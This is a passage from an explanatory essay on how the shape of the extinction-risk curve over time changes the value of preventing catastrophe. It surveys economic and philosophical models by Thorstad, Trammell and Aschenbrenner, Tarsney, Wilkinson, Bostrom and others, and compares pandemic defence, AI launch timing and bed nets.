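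The same preference for safety makes the hazard fall in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If an AI with fixed goals takes over, people can act on that preference only beforehand, by refusing to build it. Growiec and Prettner expect the rise-and-fall curve to return if the AI can correct its goals when it learns about new dangers. The models differ more in whether anyone can still respond to danger than in their economics. Both rely on estimates of γ from individual choices about money, and Growiec and Prettner caution that these may not describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

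A high risk might also discourage people from reducing it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who recognise a risk of extinction become more impatient, since they may not live to enjoy the results of an investment. Having children can partly make up for the risk of their own death, but extinction would kill the children too. For example, if people discount the future by 2% a year, a benefit that recurs every year indefinitely is worth 50 times its annual value. A 20% extinction risk per century adds 0.22 percentage points to the discount rate, which reduces the benefit's worth to 45 times its annual value.

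This effect does not necessarily weaken the case for safety. A safety measure that removes a fixed amount of risk is worth less when the future is worth less, but one that removes a fixed share, as in the growth models, prevents more deaths when the risk is high. At a 2% discount rate, halving the hazard for one year is about seven times as valuable at a hazard of 1% a year as at 0.1%. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model takes later extinction risk into account when valuing the future, and the hazard still falls.

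### Whether faster science is worth its danger

Clancy models the more immediate choice of whether to speed up science, which would improve health and incomes but bring forward the danger from engineered viruses. He finds that the benefits outweigh the harm if the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of people a year and can't end civilisation. The tournament forecasts he uses are well below that level.

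Once extinction is possible, whether faster science is beneficial depends on how much the long-run future is worth. In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, faster science is a mistake if the future is worth more than 100 years of present social welfare. Superforecasters gave an annual extinction risk about 140 times lower than the experts did. If the threshold rises in the same proportion, it would be about 14,000 years.

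These thresholds show when the shape of the risk curve matters. Suppose that every future year is worth as much as the present one. A constant 20% risk per century still leaves humanity with more than 400 expected years, so someone who trusts the experts' forecasts should oppose faster science even after compounding a very high risk. For someone who trusts the superforecasters, the answer could depend on the curve. Their forecasts from 2050 to 2100 imply an extinction risk from all causes of 0.0141% a year. If that rate never changed, humanity could expect about 7,100 more years, which is below the threshold of 14,000. If the risk later fell close to zero, the future would be worth far more than the threshold, and the danger would outweigh the benefits.

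Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. He also considers the possibility that science will eventually protect people from engineered viruses. If so, faster science could shorten the dangerous period as well as bring it forward, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

### Thorstad's objections

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's model one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts three of its assumptions.

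His first objection is that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk. This makes sense for climate change, since people burn fuel to produce what they consume. But people who think existential risk is high mostly worry about AI and engineered viruses, which become more dangerous as technology advances, even if consumption stays the same. In the 2020 model, technology is an input to producing consumption and safety, so a result about consumption may not apply to risk from technology.

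The later version largely answers this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. But it assumes that β is greater than α, so people can always reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and spending the gains from new technology on safety. Someone who thinks that no amount of spending could make superintelligence safe will reject that assumption. If β is no greater than α, survival is impossible in the model unless consumption falls towards zero.

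Thorstad's second objection is that work on safety can be dangerous. Extra labour can't stop a large asteroid with present technology, and a system able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Ord and others therefore think developing one would be a bad idea. The later version of the model mostly avoids this problem without solving it, because it has no separate safety technology and its general form allows a new technology to raise or lower the hazard. An asteroid deflector that makes the world more dangerous would count as a risky technology. But the model still assumes that giving up consumption reduces the hazard, so it is not evidence that real safety projects would do so.

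The third objection is that societies do not divide their resources in the best way. Every country benefits when another reduces extinction risk, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Short election cycles and ordinary errors of judgement make the problem worse. In a 2020 comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader quoted a similar criticism from Shulman, who objected that the model treats policy as a single decision by the whole world about how to trade consumption against danger.

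Some evidence suggests that rich societies shift resources towards safety. Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of spending and research, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But this trend is weak evidence about extinction risk, because people who buy medical care get most of the benefit themselves, while a country that prevents extinction shares the benefit with everyone.

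Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not answer the third objection. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and their appendix suggests that such a failure already exists. It cites an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over a decade would reduce that decade's existential risk from 1.85% to at most 1.75%. This would cost about 0.06% of the world's consumption and remove about 5% of the risk. If the estimate is even roughly right, the planner in their simulation would have started spending this money long ago.

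The simulation can also give a rough idea of what happens when countries do not cooperate. Suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries, each spending on safety only as much as the benefit to its own people justifies. With all other settings unchanged, the hazard would peak at about 1.6% a year in the 2150s, instead of 0.18% a year around 2049. It would still fall afterwards, but humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 2% instead of 65%.

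## How the choice of risk curve changes priorities

Preventing extinction this century does far more good if humanity would then last a million years than if it would probably die out within five hundred years. The choice of risk curve therefore affects how prevention compares with other causes and how long people should delay a dangerous technology.

Suppose the risk this century is r and some action cuts it by a fraction f. The action prevents extinction with probability f × r, so

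value of the cut = f × r × F

where F is the value of the whole future, this century included, given that humanity survives the century. Later risks enter the calculation only through F.

### The constant-risk model

The standard model began with unpublished work by Ord. Sittler, who now publishes as Tom Adamczewski, and Thorstad extended it. They assume that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that every century carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

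V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a 20% risk the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like the present one. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

If each century has value v and the same extinction risk r, then the expected value of the future if humanity survives this century, F, is v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later ones, or v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, so it is worth f × r × F, or fv. This doesn't depend on r, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century. Halving the 20% risk is ten times as likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is expected to be a tenth as long.

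Cutting a high risk looks even less valuable when the cut is measured in percentage points. A cut of one point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2% but only 0.05v if it is 20%. Sittler prefers fractions because the last few percentage points of a risk are probably the hardest to remove. He quotes Ord's conclusion that "there is no sweet spot" between a risk so high that the future is short and one too small to cut by much. The half century of civilisation gained by halving the risk is still a large benefit, but achieving it might require people to give up new technologies or accept much more surveillance.

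### Growing value and longer-lasting cuts

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the value of the nth century is n, n² or n³ times v:

| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
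| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Cubic growth represents a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed. Even with cubic growth, the reduction in risk is worth only about sixty centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and this assumes that the expansion starts now. If it started in a thousand years, humanity would have a 10.7% chance of surviving until then.

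Exponential growth in value can offset any constant risk. If the risk is 20% per century and value grows by 25% per century, or 0.22% a year, the two cancel, so the expected value of the future is infinite. Thorstad considers such endless growth implausible. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

Growth that cancels the risk for a limited time adds much less. Sittler considers a 10% risk per century and a population that grows just fast enough to offset it for fifteen centuries, ending about five times as large. He calculates that halving this century's risk would then be worth about eight centuries at today's population, but the calculation leaves out the 10% risk that appears in his formula. Including it gives 0.83 centuries.

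An action might also reduce the risk in later centuries. Removing the risk entirely for N centuries is worth Nv. Cutting it by a fraction f in every century, forever, is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56v, a permanent halving 5v and a permanent 90% cut 45v. Nobody has proposed a way to achieve a permanent 90% cut, which would still leave a risk of 2% per century.

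### The value of a short peril

Thorstad's version of the time of perils has N centuries at risk r, followed by a lower risk, r_l, in every later century. A civilisation that has just reached safety has a future worth V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first term covers the perilous centuries and can't exceed fv. The second covers everything afterwards, and it can be very large if the perils are short and the later risk is low. With r at 20%, a 10% cut is worth:

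| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(A sentence in the paper's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for the case with two perilous centuries and 0.1% afterwards, but the formula gives 16.)

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

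Thorstad's finding that higher risk makes prevention less valuable holds for constant risk and for long perilous periods, but not for short ones. The second term is largest when r equals 1/N. With two perilous centuries and 0.1% risk per century afterwards, increasing the perilous risk from 10% to 20% raises the value of a 10% cut from 9v to 16v. With ten perilous centuries, the same increase lowers it from 3.9v to 2.8v.

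The general formula gives similar results for the curves described earlier, all with a 20% risk in the first century:

| Curve | Expected number of centuries survived | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rising Weibull, k = 1.5 | 2 | 0.24v |
| Constant | 4 | 0.5v |
| One perilous century in every ten | 38 | 4.8v |
| Falling Weibull, k = 0.5 | 40 | 5v |
| Two perilous centuries, then 0.1% | 641 | 80v |
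| One-off risk, with a natural end after a billion years | 8 million | 1 million v |

The last row needs an end date because humanity would otherwise have an 80% chance of lasting forever, which makes the expected value infinite.

### Annual risks and short-lived policies

Muñoz Morán works in years instead of centuries, so he can value policies that last only as long as a government does. In his time-of-perils example, extinction risk is 20% over the first century and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years raises humanity's expected survival over the next 10,000 years from 5,117 to 5,145 years, a gain of about 28.6. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the same policy would gain about 2.5 years.

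He then applied a much smaller cut, of 0.01% of the risk for five years, to four risk curves and several paths for value. The unit is one year of the world as it is now:

| Risk curve | Constant value | Linear growth | Cubic growth | Growth up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.56 | 203 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
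| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 54,600 | 8,620 |

With constant value, the cut is worth about four hours under constant risk and three days under the time of perils. Assumptions about growth have a much larger effect. In the time-of-perils row, cubic growth multiplies the value by about 6 million (11 million in the report's text). The two assumptions also reinforce each other, since rapid growth adds little value if civilisation will probably go extinct before it happens.

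The default settings are in a notebook that accompanies the report, but they can be roughly inferred from the results. The constant-risk figures fit a risk of 20% per century, and the time-of-perils figures fit 20% for one century, then about 0.01% a year. When value is constant, the cut in risk is worth only about 5% more under the default decay than under constant risk, so the decay must be slow or stop at a high floor. A falling risk curve therefore does not by itself make prevention much more valuable.

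Adding a second great filter reduces the value of the five-year cut in risk by about a fifth. But if the cut lasts 2,000 years, the second filter increases its value by about a fifth, because the cut then protects people during both dangerous periods.

### Whether anyone today can change later risk

If two perilous centuries are followed by a 0.1% risk per century, halving this century's risk is worth about 80v. Halving the post-peril risk instead, to 0.05% in every later century, is worth about 640v. Whether this favours work on the distant future depends on how long the reduction lasts. If it lasted for only the first ten post-peril centuries, it would be worth 3.2v, and it would have to last about 270 centuries to match the 80v from halving this century's risk.

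Under a constant 20% risk, halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v, and halving the risk in all centuries is worth 5v. The permanent action again looks several times better, and again it is much harder to imagine anyone achieving it.

Ord thought some measures could have lasting effects. Sittler reports that Ord's examples were arms-control methods that work for later weapons, research on the idea of existential risk, and stable institutions for dealing with new dangers. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change. An action's benefit can also end before the action does. If a government bans a dangerous experiment for ten years, but its successor would have banned it four years later anyway, the first ban makes a difference only for those four years.

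Later generations may also reduce the risk for their own reasons. That makes work on this century's risk more valuable, because humanity would have a longer future to lose.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many estimates do not make clear who controls later risk. In one of his examples, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10^16 lives in all, and calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The calculation works only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, and most of that risk is outside the control of anyone alive today.

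The number of expected lives saved by cutting this century's extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point depends on the risk curve. If the danger is a one-off, the cut saves 100 million. If risk is high for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, it saves about 8,000. If risk stays at 20% per century, it saves 50.

Thorstad concludes that very long survival is a coordination problem between generations. Suppose the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. About 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each would have to make sacrifices that mostly benefited its descendants, and none could punish a later generation for breaking the agreement. This problem is serious if safety depends on repeated restraint, but much less so if one transition ends the danger or if people can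 build institutions that keep the risk low without fresh sacrifices.

### Pandemic defences and bed nets

Thorstad shows how these choices affect the estimated value of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated its value by assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years and ignoring every other cause of extinction. Thorstad added a constant total risk of 20% per century and limited the programme's effect to the present century.

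His calculation can be repeated for a short peril. The table gives the cost of each extra year of human life for two of the original estimates of biological risk:

| Later extinction risk | Biological risk of 0.5% to 2% per century | Biological risk of 0.005% to 0.014% per century |
|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | $0.13 to $0.50 | $18 to $50 |
| Two perilous centuries at 20%, then 0.1% | $1.60 to $6.20 | $220 to $620 |
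| Constant 20% | $250 to $1,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

(Thorstad's table prints $5 where the first cell has $0.50, but the formula gives 50 cents.)

Global health charities can add a year of life for about $100, according to Thorstad's reading of estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. At the higher biological risk, the programme is a better use of money than bed nets if the time of perils is short, but a worse one if the risk is constant. At the lower biological risk, bed nets are the better use under both curves, so the choice depends on the level of biological risk as well as the risk curve.

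A shrinking population would make the choice of curve less important. Thorstad cites the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, could then save at most 600 million expected lives, even if humanity faced no later danger. Thorstad suggests that if additional happy lives make the world better, raising the future population might do more good than preventing extinction.

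### Small credences in a safe future

Nobody has to choose a single curve. Suppose someone has a 99% credence in a constant 20% risk and a 1% credence in a two-century peril followed by 0.01% per century. A 10% cut this century is worth 0.1v under the first and 160v under the second, so its expected value is

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v = 1.7v

The 1% credence makes the cut seventeen times as valuable and accounts for 94% of its total value. Even a credence of one in 1,600 would double the value.

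In reply to a reader of his forum post, Thorstad conceded that a credence of one in a million in a strong enough version of the time of perils could make prevention astronomically valuable, but he said the reduction in value still mattered. If someone thinks the best long-term project is 10^15 times as good as the best short-term one, a credence of one in 100,000 reduces that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory, or about whether the future will be good, may reduce it by further orders of magnitude, so these doubts could together defeat the case for long-term projects even if none does so alone.

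Thorstad also pointed out that the benefit depends on which risk curve the credence is in, and that most of it comes from worlds in which the risk falls and never returns to its old level. A 1% credence that one century in every ten will be perilous raises the value of the 10% cut only from 0.1v to 0.11v. He thought a permanent fall unusual enough to deserve a credence of perhaps less than one in a billion before anyone offers an argument for it. That seems too low, since one-off dangers are familiar and a single transition to advanced AI is a real possibility. But the large benefit of a permanent fall is not evidence that it will happen, so even a small credence needs an argument.

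Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, reached mixed conclusions for a similar reason. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the paper compares spending a million dollars on public health programmes in poor countries, which would add 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on pandemic prevention research, which might prevent an existential catastrophe. One of Tarsney's models assumes that humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad reports that the research is then the better use of the money if the later extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century. If settlers pause for a thousand years at each new planet, the risk has to be below 0.145%.

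In this model, the value of the research rises with roughly the fourth power of the factor by which risk falls, because a longer-lived civilisation also settles far more stars. If the risk is ten times lower, the research is about 10,000 times as valuable. Even with a probability of only one in a thousand, the lower risk therefore contributes about ten times as much expected value as the higher risk does with a probability of 99.9%. Tarsney finds that the case for long-term projects looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but that it may depend on plausible but far from obvious empirical claims if we are unwilling to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

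The rate of later disasters also affects which long-term projects are best. A project's effects are worth most if they persist and would not have happened anyway. In the forum discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, one reader concluded that existential risks other than extinction should be a slightly lower priority, because extinction is permanent, whereas even a very stable tyranny might eventually fall, or humanity might die out under it.

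### When the expected value does not exist

Heavy tails cause a deeper problem. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson (2022) imagines humanity spreading into isolated clusters, such as distant groups of planets. Each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and life in the clusters may be good or bad on average. When founding and dying out are equally likely, the probability that the total value has size x is proportional to x^(−3/2).

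If large totals become rare too slowly, the average is undefined, because the good outcomes add up to positive infinity and the bad ones to negative infinity. This can happen even if humanity is certain to die out. If each cluster is as likely to found a new one as to die out, a civilisation that starts with one cluster survives to time t with probability 1/(1 + λt), where λ is the rate at which each cluster dies out. An exponential probability distribution over an unknown extinction rate gives the same survival curve.

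Any credence above zero in this model makes the expected value of the whole future undefined. Expected value theory then can't rank preventing extinction above doing nothing, or rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when they have identical effects on the future. Wilkinson considers risk aversion as a remedy, which might weaken the case for prioritizing the far future. He prefers an extension of expected value theory that restores these comparisons and, he argues, strengthens that case.

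The values in the earlier tables avoid the problem because they assume either a finite horizon or limited growth with a risk that never falls to zero. Muñoz Morán proves that if the risk settles at any level above zero, the expected value of the future is finite for every growth path he considers. Those limits are reasonable for comparing policies, but Wilkinson's argument applies to anyone who gives even a small probability to a future without them.

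### Discounting the distant future

Extinction risk also acts as a discount rate on public projects. Suppose safer storage of nuclear waste would give people living in 10,000 years a benefit worth $1 billion at the time. At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year, that benefit is worth about $45,000 today. At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, it is worth 20 cents. If the risk is 20% in each of the first two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, it is worth $580 million.

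A benefit due in a hundred years is worth $905 million under the Stern rate and $800 million under either of the other two curves. A single rate can thus overvalue benefits in the next century and undervalue those in the distant future. These figures discount only for extinction risk. Economists often discount climate damage at total rates of several percent a year, and at those rates almost nothing beyond a few centuries matters, whatever the extinction risk.

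Thorstad suggests that high extinction risk could replace "pure time preference" (the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later) as a reason to discount future benefits. Discounting for extinction doesn't depend on that view, which many philosophers find hard to defend. But the replacement works only if the risk stays high and people are confident that it will. If they are unsure, averaging over the possible levels of risk brings the long-run discount rate down towards the lowest plausible level, as Weitzman showed for interest rates.

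*The discount rate is not zero* uses extinction risk to argue for saving lives now. It calculates that each person saved today will have 93 descendants in a stable population, based on an expected 8,200 years before extinction and a lifespan of 88 years. It argues that advocates of bed nets should count these future generations, since advocates of preventing extinction do.

If that is right, the risk curve matters much less to the choice between them, because a longer expected future increases the number of descendants and the value of preventing extinction in the same proportion. But the figure of 93 holds only if each family line replaces itself forever. At 1.66 births per woman, each generation is about 83% as large as the one before, and one person has only about five descendants in total.

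### How long to delay advanced AI

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom finds that the best plan for people already alive is often to develop the capability for superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". According to the forum version, he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it for future work.

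Raising the life expectancy of people now alive can require much more safety progress than improving humanity's chance of survival. If the launch risk is 20% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, a year's delay improves humanity's chance of survival as long as it cuts the launch risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. In Bostrom's simplest model, where superintelligence extends the life expectancy of people now alive from 40 years to 1,400, the delay would have to cut the launch risk by about two points to raise their life expectancy, because roughly one in forty of them would die during that year.

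Suppose a ten-year pause would lower the launch risk from 20% to 15%. After allowing for the background risk, humanity's chance of surviving the launch rises from 80% to 84%. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, the pause adds about 42 centuries to humanity's expected future but shortens the life expectancy of each person alive today by about 190 years. If the later risk is 20% per century, the pause adds only about 21 years and shortens life expectancy by about 40 years.

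Someone who values humanity's long-term survival should therefore strongly favour the pause under the first curve. Under the second, the pause has little benefit and places a heavy burden on people alive today. The hope that AI will end the time of perils thus becomes a reason to launch it more slowly, as long as the delay makes the launch safer. People commonly associate that hope with a faster launch.

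The results for living people also depend on whether they would accept the gamble. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries about his own chances of living from 58 to 65. Average life expectancy can rise even when the chance of early death is large. Bostrom's more complex models partly address this by giving extra years less weight when someone already has many.

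Developers may also respond to better safety methods by taking more risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that launch risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more. If a company plans to launch once the risk falls to 5%, a new safety technique may lead it to launch sooner at the same risk. Sharing the technique with a rival willing to launch at 10% could bring forward that more dangerous launch.

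### What holds without the far future

Some priorities don't depend on the curve. If two projects both reduce extinction risk this century, the better one removes more risk per dollar, because the same factor F multiplies the value of both. A donor choosing between AI safety and pandemic defences on this basis doesn't need to know whether either danger will return after 2100. The curve matters when the donor compares either project with malaria prevention, or with a project that reduces risk in a later century.

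Prevention can also be worth its cost when only the benefits to people already alive are counted. Shulman and Thornley estimated that spending $400 billion would reduce the risk over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, that would save eight million expected lives at $50,000 each. If each person has 40 years left on average, the cost is $1,250 per year of life. According to Thorstad, many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the spending would meet their standards even if it achieved only a tenth of the estimated reduction.

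By the same measure, bed nets are still more than ten times as cost-effective as preventing extinction. A government that cares only about its present citizens could therefore have good reason to spend much more on prevention, while a donor who can help anyone alive today would do better to buy bed nets. At these prices, the donor can justify choosing prevention only if they count future people and expect enough of them to exist.
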